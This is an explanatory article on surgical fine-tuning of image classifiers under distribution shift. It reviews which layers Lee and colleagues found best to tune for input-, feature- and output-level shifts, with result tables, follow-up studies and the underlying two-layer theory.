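# Which layers of a neural network must change to repair a distribution shift

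## What does it mean to repair a distribution shift by changing only some layers?

A neural network that classifies images computes its answers using a large number of adjustable values, called weights or parameters, which are set by training on labelled examples. The trained network usually works well on new images of the same sort, but it often works badly when the images change, such as when a camera produces grainier pictures, a hospital buys a different scanner, or a category comes to include things that the training set lacked. Researchers call such a change a distribution shift. One remedy is to train the network a little further on a small labelled sample of the new data, changing either all the weights or only some of them. Because weights are arranged in layers, researchers usually choose which ones to change layer by layer.

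### A network as a chain of layers

An image classifier applies a sequence of layers to its input, written $f = f_n \circ \cdots \circ f_1$. The first layer $f_1$ acts on the pixels, each later layer acts on the output of the one before it, and the last layer $f_n$, called the head, produces one score per class. Each layer $f_i$ has its own weights $\theta_i$. The layers before the head make up the backbone, and their outputs are called features. Deep networks can have dozens of layers, so experimenters often treat several consecutive layers as a single block.

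Training typically starts from random weights. A loss function measures how far the network's scores are from the correct label. Backpropagation computes how the loss would change with each weight, working from the head back to the first layer, and gradient descent moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Training the eight-layer network in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) took 70 passes through 1.3 million labelled photographs, or about twelve days on one graphics processor.

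Layers come to detect different features, although nothing in this procedure assigns them particular roles. Zeiler and Fergus traced strong responses in each layer back to the image patches that caused them. The second layer responded to corners and to edges combined with colours, the third to textures such as mesh, the fourth to dog faces and birds' legs, and the fifth to whole objects in varied poses.

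Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, measured the same progression by copying layers from one network to another. They split the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a collection of photographs, into two halves and trained a network on one half. They then copied its first few layers, froze them, and trained new layers on top for the other half. Copying the first two layers worked almost perfectly for the new classes. Including the third worked slightly worse, and copying up to any of layers four to seven worked clearly worse, because later features were more specific to the classes they were trained on.

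A control experiment complicates this neat picture. Yosinski and colleagues also froze the lower layers of a network and retrained the upper ones from scratch on the *same* classes. Accuracy fell when the cut came in the middle, most of all around layers four and five. Neighbouring layers had adjusted to one another while training together, and fresh upper layers could not recover the fit. Layers have characteristic contents, then, but they are not spare parts. (Repairing a network is gentler than this experiment, since the layers under repair start from their trained weights.)

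These are old networks, but the progression from edges to meaning holds in much larger recent classifiers. Mahaut and Baroni (2026), in *Similarity of Processing Steps in Vision Model Representations*, compared which images lie close together in each layer's features in four big vision models. In the early layers of all four, more than 48% of an image's ten nearest neighbours shared a low-level property with it, such as colour warmth, density of edges or roughness of texture, compared with about 15% expected by chance. In the late layers of the two models trained as classifiers, that share dropped markedly, and neighbours increasingly showed things with the same name. Of the other two, DINOv2, which learns without class labels, kept low-level information to the end alongside the meaning. iGPT, trained to predict the next pixel, grouped images by meaning best in its middle layers and then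 lost much of that grouping. What "early" and "late" layers represent therefore depends somewhat on what the network learned to do.

### Tuning all the layers, or a few

The source distribution is the data a network was trained on, and the target distribution is the changed data it must now handle. Typically, the source data might be the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and the target data 1,000 corrupted images of the same kind. The network trains on the source data and then trains further on the small target sample. Success is measured by its accuracy on other target images not used for tuning.

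Full fine-tuning lets every layer change during this second stage. Last-layer retraining, at the other extreme, freezes the backbone and fits a new head on held-out data. This takes little compute because, with fixed features, the task reduces to logistic regression. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) argued in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* that it often suffices when the problem is a misleading cue.

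Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, put these options into one frame. Choose a set $S$ of layers and solve

$$\min_{\theta_i,\; i \in S} \; \hat{L}_{\text{target}}\big(f(\theta_1, \ldots, \theta_n)\big),$$

where $\hat{L}_{\text{target}}$ is the loss on the target sample and every $\theta_i$ outside $S$ keeps its source value. With $S = \{1, \ldots, n\}$ this is full fine-tuning, and with $S = \{n\}$ only the head moves. Surgical fine-tuning means picking a small contiguous $S$, usually one block. The unusual part of the proposal was that $S$ could sit at the start of the network. Common practice was to keep the early layers, on the ground that their features are general, and to adapt the last few. Setting $S = \{1\}$ does the reverse: the first layer learns to process the changed input, and everything above it carries on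 as before.

Freezing some layers can help because target data are usually scarce. With unlimited target data it could not help, since full fine-tuning can reach any network that changing the first block alone can reach. But the two classifiers in Mahaut and Baroni's comparison each have over 300 million weights, whereas Lee and colleagues tuned on 400 images in some of their experiments. Many settings of the weights fit 400 images perfectly but do poorly on new images. In 2014, Yosinski and colleagues gave this problem, overfitting, as the usual reason to freeze copied layers when the new dataset is small.

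Lee and colleagues consider a hypothetical case in which changing only the first-layer weights, to some $\theta_1^*$, would bring the target loss to zero. Tuning only the first layer can find these weights from few examples. Full fine-tuning may also change the later layers, which were already right, and so lose accuracy on images outside the sample. The advantage of tuning only the first layer should shrink as target data increase, and in their tests on corrupted images it did.

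Tuning every layer can also damage features the network learned in pretraining. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) shows how this happens in a simplified two-layer linear network. Gradient descent changes the features only along directions that occur in the tuning examples, and the head adapts to the changed features. An input unlike the tuning examples still produces the old features, which no longer match the new head.

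Kumar and colleagues compared full fine-tuning with training only the head across ten datasets. Full fine-tuning had higher average accuracy on data like the tuning data (85% against 83%) but lower accuracy on data that differed from it (59% against 66%). The order could reverse when the original features were poor or the difference was small. Their test was harder than a repair because they tested on a distribution that the tuning sample did not come from. Their mechanism still applies to repairs to the extent that a few hundred images leave much of the target distribution uncovered.

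### Three places where a shift can occur

If some layers are already right for the target data, it would help to know in advance which ones. To address this, Lee and colleagues sorted shifts by where the change occurs between pixels and label.

In an input-level shift, the raw inputs change while their content and labels stay the same. For example, a photograph of a horse keeps the label "horse" after heavy digital noise is added. The standard test set for this kind of shift, CIFAR-10-C, consists of CIFAR-10 images with corruptions such as noise, blur, frost and compression damage.

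A feature-level shift keeps the same classes but changes the subtypes within them. *BREEDS* (Santurkar, Tsipras and Mądry, 2020) built benchmarks of this kind by grouping ImageNet's classes into broader ones and dividing the members of each group between source and target. In its Entity-30 benchmark, the source images of the class "vegetable" show zucchini, cucumbers, butternut squash and artichokes, while the target images show cauliflower, spaghetti squash, acorn squash and cardoons. Features that identify a cucumber may be of little use for identifying a cauliflower, even though the images are clean and the meaning of "vegetable" is unchanged.

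People who sorted such images into one of two groups did almost as well on the new subtypes as on the original ones. Standard networks, tested on the full task, lost more than 30% in accuracy in most cases. Retraining the last layer on the new subtypes recovered only part of the loss, which suggests that the problem was at least partly in earlier layers.

An output-level shift changes the relation between the network's final features and the labels. Swapped labels are the simplest case. In CIFAR-Flip, a synthetic test that Lee and colleagues used, each label $y$ from 0 to 9 becomes $9 - y$, so aeroplanes are now labelled "truck" and trucks are labelled "aeroplane". The network can still tell the two apart as well as before, but it gives them the wrong labels.

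Lee and colleagues sometimes call this a "label shift", and here the vocabulary can mislead, because in statistics the term has a narrower meaning. Teisseyre and Mielniczuk (2025), in *A generalized approach to label shift*, give the standard definition: the class frequencies $p(y)$ change, while $p(x \mid y)$, the distribution of inputs within each class, stays fixed. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) illustrates it with diagnosis. A disease may become more common over time while its symptoms remain what they were. (The companion term, covariate shift, covers the case where $p(x)$ changes and $p(y \mid x)$ does not.)

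CIFAR-Flip is not a label shift in this sense, because its ten classes are equally frequent before and after the swap. The swap leaves $p(y)$ unchanged but completely changes which images belong to each label. Output-level shift is a broader category that covers any change in how features map to labels.

### Misleading cues, groups and the worst-group score

Lee and colleagues also classify a shift as output-level when a misleading cue stops predicting the label. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a network that may seem to recognise cows perfectly and then fail on a cow at the beach. Most of the cows in its training images stood on grass, and it learned to rely on the grass. An ordinary test set cannot expose the problem because its cows stand on grass too.

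The grass is a spurious cue because it predicts the label in the source data but not in the target data. The animal's shape is a core feature because it predicts the label in both.

Two datasets dominate research on such cues. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) introduced one of them, Waterbirds, which was made by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. The task is to classify each bird as a waterbird, such as a gull or mallard, or a landbird. In the training images, 95% of waterbirds appear against ocean or lake and 95% of landbirds against forest. In the test images, each type appears equally often on land and on water.

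For the other dataset they took CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, and set the task of telling blond hair from darker hair, with gender as the spurious cue. Each combination of a label and a value of the cue forms a group. *Mind the GAP* (2024) gives the size of every group in the training data:

| Dataset | Group | Training images |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Landbird on land | 3,498 |
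| Waterbirds | Landbird on water | 184 |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird on land | 56 |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird on water | 1,057 |
| CelebA | Non-blond woman | 71,629 |
| CelebA | Non-blond man | 66,874 |
| CelebA | Blond woman | 22,880 |
| CelebA | Blond man | 1,387 |

A rule that looked only at the background would classify 95% of the Waterbirds training images correctly, but it would be wrong for every image in the two small groups. In CelebA, gender is a useful cue mainly for men. Only 2% of the men are blond, so "man" is an excellent predictor of "not blond", and blond men are the group at risk of being misclassified. "Woman" predicts little, because about three quarters of the women are not blond either.

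Average accuracy hides failures of this sort. Waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the training images, so getting all of them wrong would lower average accuracy by only about one point if groups are weighted by their share of the training data. Researchers therefore report worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy on any group. Sagawa and colleagues found that a network with standard training averaged 97.3% on Waterbirds but only 60.0% on its worst group. On CelebA the two figures were 94.8% and 41.1%.

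The case for grouping a broken cue with swapped labels is less clear than the case for calling a noisy photograph an input-level shift. The grouping rests on an experiment by Kirichenko and colleagues, who trained a network on their own version of Waterbirds with the usual 95% correlation between bird type and background. The network scored 73.8% on its worst group. When they tested it on the same birds against plain grey, its worst-group score rose to 93.7%, close to the 95.5% of a network trained only on grey backgrounds. The backbone had evidently learned to recognise the birds. They concluded that the head gave too much weight to the background, which a new head could correct.

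Statistically, too, the change is in how a cue relates to the label. Teisseyre and Mielniczuk describe a closely related change, which they call conditional probability shift. In their example, a disease affects 40% of older and 20% of younger people in the source population, but 50% and 10% in the target population. If the two age groups are equally large, 30% of people are ill in both populations, so there is no label shift. But a classifier that learned the old link between age and illness will now make errors because of it. In Waterbirds, the background corresponds to age. To repair a network on that dataset, Lee and colleagues tuned on 100 images from each of the four groups, a sample in which the background carries no information about the bird.

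Overall, they found that the best block to tune depended on the kind of shift, with early blocks best for corrupted images and late blocks best for altered labels. For spurious cues, though, changing only the head requires a backbone whose features represent bird and background reasonably separately. It can fail when core and spurious information share the same features, which is called entanglement. This leaves open whether the kind of shift determines which layers have to change.

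## Which layers worked best for which shift in the original experiments?

Lee and colleagues tested whether the best layers to tune depend on the kind of shift by applying the same procedure to nine shifts. They tuned one block at a time on a small labelled target sample and compared the best block with full fine-tuning. Tuning the best block did better on all seven of their main datasets, and the position of that block ranged from the front of the network for corrupted images to the last layer for altered labels. The margins were between 0.4 and 7.9 percentage points, and some could be due to chance.

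### Networks, data and tuning

The two tests built on CIFAR-10 used a ResNet-26 trained from scratch. ResNets are convolutional networks, which process an image by sliding small filters across it, and the number in the name counts layers. The ResNet-26 has three blocks of convolutional layers followed by a last layer. The tests on the other five datasets used a ResNet-50, which has four blocks and a last layer. It started from weights trained on ImageNet and was then trained on the source data.

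ImageNet-C applies corruptions such as fog, blur and noise to photographs from ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Living-17, a companion to Entity-30, has 17 animal categories whose subtypes differ between source and target. For both sets of corrupted images, Lee and colleagues used only the most severe of five corruption levels and averaged the results over 14 or 15 kinds of corruption.

The target samples were small, with five labelled images per class for ImageNet-C, 50 per class for Living-17 and Entity-30, and 100 for each of the four groups in Waterbirds and in CelebA. For each method, Lee and colleagues tried three learning rates, which set the size of each training step. They used a further set of labelled target images to choose the rate and decide when to stop training. They ran each experiment three times with different random seeds.

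### The seven main comparisons

The table gives accuracy on target images in per cent, with the standard error over the three runs in brackets.

| Kind of shift | Dataset | Images for tuning | Before tuning | All layers | Best single block | Which block won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input-level | CIFAR-10-C | 1,000 | 52.6 | 79.9 (0.7) | 82.8 (0.6) | First |
| Input-level | ImageNet-C | 5,000 | 18.2 | 50.7 (0.1) | 51.6 (0.1) | First |
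| Feature-level | Living-17 | 850 | 80.7 | 92.8 (0.7) | 93.2 (0.3) | Middle |
| Feature-level | Entity-30 | 1,500 | 58.6 | 79.3 (0.6) | 81.2 (0.6) | Middle or later |
| Output-level | CIFAR-Flip | not stated | 0 | 85.9 (0.4) | 93.8 (0.1) | Last layer |
| Output-level | Waterbirds | 400 | 31.7 | 88.0 (1.2) | 89.9 (1.2) | Last layer |
| Output-level | CelebA | 400 | 27.8 | 82.2 (1.3) | 86.2 (0.8) | Last layer |

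Fine-tuning the whole network produced most of the accuracy gain that tuning the best block did. On ImageNet-C, full fine-tuning raised accuracy by 32.5 points, and tuning only the best block raised it by another 0.9. The ratio is smaller in the other rows of the table, but in every row full fine-tuning improved on no tuning by far more than the best block improved on full fine-tuning.

The Waterbirds and CelebA rows probably report worst-group accuracy, although Lee and colleagues describe all these figures as average accuracy on the target distribution. For these two datasets, the target distribution contains the four groups in equal numbers. A classifier that used only the background would be right on two groups and wrong on the other two, so it would average 50%, and an average of 31.7% would be worse than guessing.

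The first block's advantage on corrupted images looks real, though small on ImageNet-C, but the advantage of a single block on Waterbirds and Living-17 could easily be luck. If the runs are treated as independent, dividing each gap by its standard error gives about 19 for CIFAR-Flip, 6 for ImageNet-C, 3 for CIFAR-10-C, 2.6 for CelebA and 2.2 for Entity-30, but only 1.1 for Waterbirds and 0.5 for Living-17. These ratios are rough because each method had only three runs. They are probably too low for the corrupted images, since the standard error Lee and colleagues report is the average of the errors for the individual corruptions, and an average over 14 corruptions should vary less than the result for any one of them.

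Lee and colleagues point out that when tuning a single block only matches full fine-tuning, the frozen layers did not need to change. On Waterbirds, then, the safe conclusion is that training a new last layer on 400 balanced images did as well as retraining the whole network.

### Why the largest gap may be flattering

CIFAR-Flip gives the clearest result and is the most artificial of the seven tests. Reversing the ten labels leaves none of them in place, so the network now misclassifies every image it used to classify correctly, and its score before tuning is zero. The last layer holds one row of weights per class, and reversing the order of those ten rows restores the original accuracy exactly, without changing any features. Changes to the backbone are therefore unnecessary and could reduce accuracy.

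So last-layer tuning should win here, and it did, by 7.9 points. But the size of the gap is partly due to the settings. On the CIFAR datasets, Lee and colleagues tried learning rates of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 for last-layer tuning, and 0.001, 0.0001 and 0.00001 for every other method. Their optimiser, Adam, changes each weight by an amount roughly proportional to the learning rate. The last layer could therefore change up to a hundred times more per step when tuned alone than when tuned with everything else, and it has to change a lot in this task because the weights for each class must turn into those for another. Both methods had 15 passes through the data. Full fine-tuning with a faster rate for the last layer might have closed part of the gap, but Lee and colleagues did not test this.

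### What the choice of block costs

The "best single block" column is the result of a search. Lee and colleagues tuned every block, scored each on held-out target images, and kept the winner. For a ResNet-50 with three learning rates, that makes 15 candidate configurations against three for full fine-tuning. Because the images that decided the winner were separate from those that measured final accuracy, the search does not directly inflate the final score. It does use up labelled images, however, and a person with few of them could have added them to the tuning sample instead. (Lee and colleagues also tried rules that weight the layers automatically in one run; the best of these fell between full fine-tuning and the search on most datasets.)

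Freezing layers also helps less when there is more target data. On CIFAR-10-C, Lee and colleagues varied the target set from about ten images, one per class, to about ten thousand. Tuning only the first block matched or beat full fine-tuning across that range, but its lead narrowed as the target set grew. The 2.9-point gap in the table was measured with 1,000 images and should not be assumed to hold for much larger target sets.

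The comparison covers only neighbouring layers, grouped into the architecture's existing blocks. It does not test combinations of distant layers, such as the first block with the last layer. The table also does not show how much better the best block performed than its neighbours, which matters if the aim is to locate the damage and not just repair it.

### Subtypes, hospital slides and satellite images

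Living-17 produced the weakest of the seven results, probably because the ResNet-50 was pretrained on ImageNet and the benchmark draws its subtypes from ImageNet's classes. The network had therefore already been trained on the "new" subtypes under their own labels. This may be why it scored 80.7% without any tuning, which left little room for one block to outperform another.

Lee and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different starting point, CLIP ViT-B/16. CLIP is a model that OpenAI trained to match images with their captions. ViT stands for vision transformer, a network that cuts an image into patches, converts each patch into a list of numbers in an embedding layer, and then passes the patches through attention blocks, which combine information across the image. Grouping its layers from input to output, they obtained these accuracies on Living-17:

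| No tuning | First layers | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 | Last layer | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65.6 | 74.6 | 75.3 | 81.6 | 86.1 | 82.9 | 72.6 | 77.3 |

This is much better evidence for repairing the middle layers than the ResNet figures. Accuracy climbs steadily up to the third block and drops after it. Tuning the third block beats full fine-tuning by 8.8 points, and the run-to-run errors are all below two points. Tuning only the last layer worked worst, which agrees with Santurkar and colleagues' earlier finding on such benchmarks that a new last layer recovers only part of the lost accuracy.

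The remaining two tests used naturally occurring shifts. Camelyon17 contains tissue images from five hospitals that use different equipment and preparation methods. The network trained on about 450,000 of these images. Tuning then used 100 labelled images from the target distribution, with another 100 to choose the settings. FMoW (Functional Map of the World) contains satellite images of 62 types of building and land use. Its target images came from Africa, and tuning used 62 of them, one per type.

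Here Lee and colleagues also changed the optimiser. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) moves each weight in proportion to its gradient, whereas AdamW rescales each weight's step according to the recent size of its gradients. The choice might have mattered a great deal, because *How to Finetune Vision Models with SGD* had found that the two optimisers perform similarly on images close to the pretraining data but differently when the shift is large. The table shows accuracy in per cent, with standard deviations over three runs in brackets. ViT-L/14 is a larger CLIP model.

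| Test | No tuning | Embedding layer | First three blocks | Last three blocks | Last layer | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17, SGD | 86.2 | 95.6 (0.4) | 92.5 (0.5) | 87.5 (4.1) | 90.1 (1.5) | 92.3 (1.7) |
| Camelyon17, AdamW | 96.2 | 96.9 (0.1) | 95.0 (0.2) | 96.6 (0.1) | 96.7 (0.1) | 96.4 (0.4) |
| FMoW, SGD | 35.5 | 36.0 (0.1) | 39.8 (1.0) | 44.9 (2.6) | 36.9 (5.5) | 38.9 (0.5) |
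| FMoW, AdamW | 41.7 | 41.8 (0.1) | 26.7 (1.3) | 46.1 (2.3) | 42.6 (0.1) | 29.2 (2.6) |
| FMoW, AdamW, ViT-L/14 | 50.3 | 50.1 (1.6) | 51.6 (0.9) | 52.4 (0.6) | 52.3 (0.3) | 52.9 (1.2) |

With SGD, changing only the embedding layer worked best on the hospital images, while changing the last three attention blocks worked best on the satellite images (FMoW). Lee and colleagues explain this by likening the hospital shift to an input-level one, since lighting differs between hospitals, and the satellite shift to a feature-level one, since the shape and spacing of buildings differ between regions. The explanation is reasonable, but it is looser than a prediction. Real shifts aren't labeled by type, and regions also differ in light, vegetation and soil, so the satellite shift could easily have been described as input-level if changing the embedding layer had worked best there.

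AdamW shrank the advantage on Camelyon17 from 3.3 points to 0.5, mainly because Lee and colleagues also used it for the source training, and the resulting network already scored 96.2% on the new hospital without any tuning. On FMoW, full fine-tuning of the smaller model became unstable and dropped to 29.2%, well below the score without tuning, while tuning only the last three blocks reached 46.1%. With the larger model, full fine-tuning had the highest average, but its half-point lead over tuning the last three blocks was well within the noise. Of these three cases, the choice of layers made a large difference only for the smaller model on FMoW.

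### Noise in a known place

In all these tests, the location of the damage is a guess based on what changed in the images. Lee and colleagues therefore ran another experiment where they knew the location. They added random noise to the weights of one block in a ResNet-26 trained on CIFAR-10, then tuned each block in turn on images from the ordinary CIFAR-10 test set. The images are clean and the labels are correct, so any error comes from the damaged weights.

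| Block tuned | Noise in first block | Noise in second block | Noise in third block | Noise in last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 92.5 | 27.7 | 27.2 | 37.4 |
| Second | 68.8 | 92.6 | 46.6 | 61.0 |
| Third | 48.0 | 59.7 | 92.1 | 92.0 |
| Last layer | 33.7 | 34.8 | 62.0 | 91.8 |
| All | 87.8 | 91.9 | 92.0 | 91.3 |

Tuning the damaged block restored accuracy to about 92% wherever the noise was, and tuning a different block usually failed badly. Among the three convolutional blocks, later blocks compensated for noise in earlier ones better than the reverse. Tuning the second block when the noise was in the first gave 68.8% accuracy, compared with 27.7% for tuning the first when the noise was in the second. A plausible reason is that a later block can learn to use garbled features as long as they still contain the information, whereas an earlier block has to find inputs that make a faulty,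 frozen block give the right output. The pattern reversed for the last layer, which compensated for noise in each block less well than that block compensated for noise in the last layer, probably because a single linear layer can do little to rework the features it receives.

When the noise was in the last layer, tuning the third block worked as well (92.0%) as tuning the last layer itself (91.8%). The third block evidently learned to produce features that suited the damaged weights above it. A successful repair in one block therefore does not prove that the fault was there. This is also true of real shifts such as Waterbirds. When a new last layer fixes the problem, the fault may lie in the last layer, or the new layer may be compensating for something below it.

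Lee and colleagues concluded from this experiment that tuning parameters other than the damaged ones may do harm. The results support that mainly for the first block, where full fine-tuning lagged by 4.7 points. For the other three positions it lagged by 0.7, 0.1 and 0.5 points. The experiment also assumes that the problem lies in one block, which is what is most in doubt for real data. It shows that damage confined to one block can be repaired by tuning that block. The evidence on whether a grainy photograph amounts to such damage in the first block comes from the corrupted-image results themselves.

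### Earlier hints and later tests

Repairing early layers had some precedent in medical imaging. *Rethinking U-net Skip Connections for Biomedical Image Segmentation* (2024) describes an earlier study by Shirokikh and colleagues on the U-Net, a network that outlines structures in scans. With little target data, tuning its early layers worked considerably better than tuning deeper layers or the whole network. But the same paper calls the findings on which layers are most sensitive to a shift contradictory. For blurred and noisy photographs, *Improving Image Classification Robustness through Selective CNN-Filters Fine-Tuning* (2019) had found that tuning the most affected filters in several layers worked better than tuning any one layer. That result seems to conflict with the idea that corruption calls for changes in one place, although it concerns selected filters, not whole blocks.

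Chiatti, Bertoglio and colleagues (2023) ran the closest thing to a field-data replication of Lee and colleagues' experiments in *Surgical fine-tuning for Grape Bunch Segmentation under Visual Domain Shifts*. They trained a network, again with a ResNet-50 backbone, to outline bunches of grapes in photographs from Brazil. They then tuned it on part of a collection of 73 images that a mobile robot took in an Italian vineyard in 2021, and tested it on images taken there in 2022. The scores below are average precision, which measures how well the predicted outlines match the real ones on a scale from 0 to 1.

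| Part tuned | Same variety, a year later | A year later, with more foliage | New white variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| First convolutional layer | 0.101 | 0.220 | no predictions |
| Block 1 | 0.296 | 0.405 | 0.017 |
| Block 2 | 0.395 | 0.469 | 0.047 |
| Block 3 | 0.277 | 0.391 | 0.070 |
| Block 4 | 0.226 | 0.332 | 0.059 |
| Output heads only | 0.226 | 0.290 | 0.021 |
| All layers | 0.254 | 0.342 | 0.022 |

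Tuning one block again beat tuning the whole network, by a wide margin on the first two test sets. The best block also did better on the new variety, but every score there was so low that the repair had mostly failed. Tuning the third block together with the layers that combine features at different scales raised the score in the last column to 0.102. Chiatti and colleagues class the change of year and the extra foliage as input-level shifts. In the original pattern, the first block works best for such shifts, but here the second did. The third block worked best for changes of grape variety.

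This is a partial failure to replicate, and the design makes it hard to tell how serious it is. The labels describe the change from the 2021 to the 2022 images, but the tuned block had to adapt to the change from Brazil to Italy, which combined a new vineyard, a new variety and a new camera. Tuning a middle block might well be the best repair for such a mixed shift. Each test set also contains only about 100 to 140 bunches of grapes. The order of the repairs did replicate, since the block that worked best for a new variety was deeper than the block that worked best for a new season.

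A test in a fairness setting departs further from the pattern. *Last-Layer Fairness Fine-tuning is Simple and Effective for Neural Networks* (2023) tuned different blocks on a balanced sample, much as Lee and colleagues had done for spurious cues, but also penalised unequal treatment of groups. Tuning any part except the input layer worked, and block 1 typically did best, although the paper proposes retraining the last layer. The added penalty makes this a different task from repairing Waterbirds, but it is another case in which tuning any of several parts of a network could make the same repair.

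The boundaries between the three types of shift are also less clear than their names suggest. In *Seq-to-Final*, Ji, Alaa and Sontag (2024) used the same three categories to build a benchmark of changes over time. They count rotating every image by 30 degrees as an input-level shift, but if the direction of rotation depends on the class, they call the shift intermediate and expect it to need larger changes in the model. The pixels change in much the same way in both cases, but only in the first can a single correction at the input work for every image.

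No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have rerun the seven original comparisons block by block, but two are relevant to them. *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization* (2025) trained small classifiers on the features of individual layers in a ResNet-18, using corrupted versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with more classes. The layers with the most useful features differed between the two datasets, even under similar corruptions. This suggests that the type of corruption alone may not determine the best layer, though it does not directly contradict the first-block result, because using a layer's features is different from tuning the layer.

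In *Critical Damping as a Momentum Schedule*, Pasichnyk (2026) withdrew an earlier version's claim that gradients on misclassified images reveal which layers to retrain. After dividing a ResNet-18 into seven groups of layers, Pasichnyk tuned all 35 possible sets of three groups. The set chosen using the gradients ranked 11th, no better than a random choice. The network was correcting ordinary mistakes on CIFAR-10, with no shift in the data, so the finding does not count against Lee and colleagues' results. But it shows that a chosen set of layers can look good until someone tries the alternatives. Lee and colleagues tried each block on its own, which protects their main comparison from this error, but they did not try combinations of blocks.

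## Why should the place of the shift decide the place of the repair?

In the original experiments, tuning the first block worked best for corrupted images, and tuning the last layer worked best for altered labels. The natural explanation is that a change made at one point is easiest to undo at that point. Lee and colleagues analyzed this idea mathematically in a two-layer network. They first asked which layer could make the repair with unlimited data, and then why changing the other layer as well might do harm when data are scarce.

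### What a single layer can undo

Their network is

$$f(x) = v^\top \phi(Bx).$$

The input $x$ is a list of $d$ numbers. The first layer, a matrix $B$, turns it into $k$ numbers, one for each hidden unit. The function $\phi$, called ReLU, replaces negative values with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The last layer, $v$, multiplies each hidden unit's result by a weight and adds up the products to give a single output. The loss is the squared difference between this output and the label $y$. Training has already brought the loss on the source data to zero.

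Suppose the inputs change and the labels do not, so that $x_{\text{target}} = A\,x_{\text{source}}$ for some fixed invertible matrix $A$. Invertible means that $A$ destroys no information, so another matrix $A^{-1}$ can reverse it. Replacing $B$ with $BA^{-1}$ then gives

$$v^\top\phi(BA^{-1}x_{\text{target}}) = v^\top\phi(BA^{-1}A\,x_{\text{source}}) = v^\top\phi(B\,x_{\text{source}}) = y.$$

So a new first layer can always bring the target loss to zero, which is one half of Proposition 1. The other half is that a new last layer may not be able to. For example, let $A = -I$, which reverses the sign of every input number (if pixel values are measured from mid-grey, this gives a photographic negative). Suppose every hidden unit received a positive number for every source input. On the target inputs, the hidden units all receive negative numbers and output zero, so the network's output is zero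 for every target image, whatever the values in $v$.

Proposition 2 reverses the roles. The inputs stay the same and each label becomes $y_{\text{target}} = t\,y_{\text{source}}$. A new last layer $tv$ gives the right answers at once. Changing only the first layer can fail when $t = -1$. If every weight in $v$ is positive, the output cannot fall below zero, because hidden units never output negative numbers, yet the correct answers are now negative. (The main text of the paper misprints the last inequality as "$= 0$". The appendix correctly has the loss above zero.)

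The positive halves hold for every $A$ and every $t$, but the negative halves only show that bad cases exist, and small changes to the network remove them. With two hidden units and $v = (1, -1)$, swapping the two rows of $B$ reverses the sign of every output, so the first layer can handle $t = -1$. If the rows of $B$ come in pairs $b$ and $-b$, reversing the inputs swaps the two values in each pair, and a new last layer can swap their weights to match. Trained networks have many hidden units and weights of both signs, so tuning the wrong layer will probably fail less completely than in the proofs. When Lee and colleagues added noise to the last layer of a real network, tuning the block below it worked as well as tuning the last layer.

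A later paper, *The Expressive Power of Tuning Only the Normalization Layers* (2023), makes this point more strongly. Normalisation layers sit between the other layers and only rescale and shift the values passing through them. The paper proves that tuning these layers alone, in a sufficiently wide or deep network whose other weights are random, can reproduce any given smaller network. So several different sets of weights *could* often make a given repair.

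### Swapped labels and changed class frequencies

With several classes, the scores are $z = Wh + c$, where $h$ is the vector of features, $W$ is the last layer's weight matrix and $c$ contains one constant per class. Reordering the rows of $W$ and the entries of $c$ repairs CIFAR-Flip. This corresponds to multiplying $v$ by $t$ in Proposition 2.

A change in class frequencies needs even less. Let the frequencies go from $p(y)$ to $q(y)$ in a label shift in the statistical sense. By Bayes' rule, $p(y \mid x)$ is proportional to $p(x \mid y)\,p(y)$. Since such a shift leaves $p(x \mid y)$ unchanged,

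$$q(y \mid x) \;\propto\; p(y \mid x)\,\frac{q(y)}{p(y)}.$$

Taking logarithms, the repair adds $\log\big(q(y)/p(y)\big)$ to the score of each class. Only $c$ changes.

Suppose a network learned to tell dogs from cats on equal numbers of each, and now works where 90% of the animals are dogs. The correction raises the dog score by $\log(0.9/0.5) \approx 0.59$ and lowers the cat score by about 1.61, since $\log(0.1/0.5) \approx -1.61$. If the network originally gave a picture a 20% chance of showing a dog, the corrected weights are $0.2 \times 1.8 = 0.36$ for dog and $0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.16$ for cat, which makes the chance of a dog $0.36/0.52$, or 69%. The network now answers "dog" whenever its original probability for dog was above 10%. With two classes, the correction is equivalent to moving the decision threshold, as *Online Bayesian Imbalanced Learning with Bregman-Calibrated Deep Networks*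 (2026) notes.

The formula assumes that the network's probabilities are correct for the source data, but they often are not. *Selecting Informative Conformal Prediction Sets with an Optimized FCR-Controlled Approach* (2026) warns that adding constants is not enough when the probabilities are wrong. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) first corrects the probabilities on held-out source data, then estimates $q(y)$ from unlabeled target inputs. *Prior2Posterior* (2024) derives $p(y)$ from the network's predictions instead of the training set's class counts, which can be a poor guide to the frequencies the network has effectively learned. These refinements only rescale or shift the final scores, so they leave the backbone unchanged.

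### Why changing every layer can do worse

Full fine-tuning is free to make the same change as surgical fine-tuning and leave everything else alone, so we still need a reason why surgical fine-tuning should do better. Lee and colleagues' Theorem 1 addresses this question for a linear network, with $\phi$ removed, whose source inputs occupy only some of the directions in input space. Half of the target inputs come from the source distribution, and half lie in new directions perpendicular to the old ones. The same rule gives the correct labels for both. Lee and colleagues show that for some shifts of this kind, with probability as close to one as desired, tuning the first layer ends with zero loss on the whole target distribution, while full fine-tuning has a positive loss throughout training.

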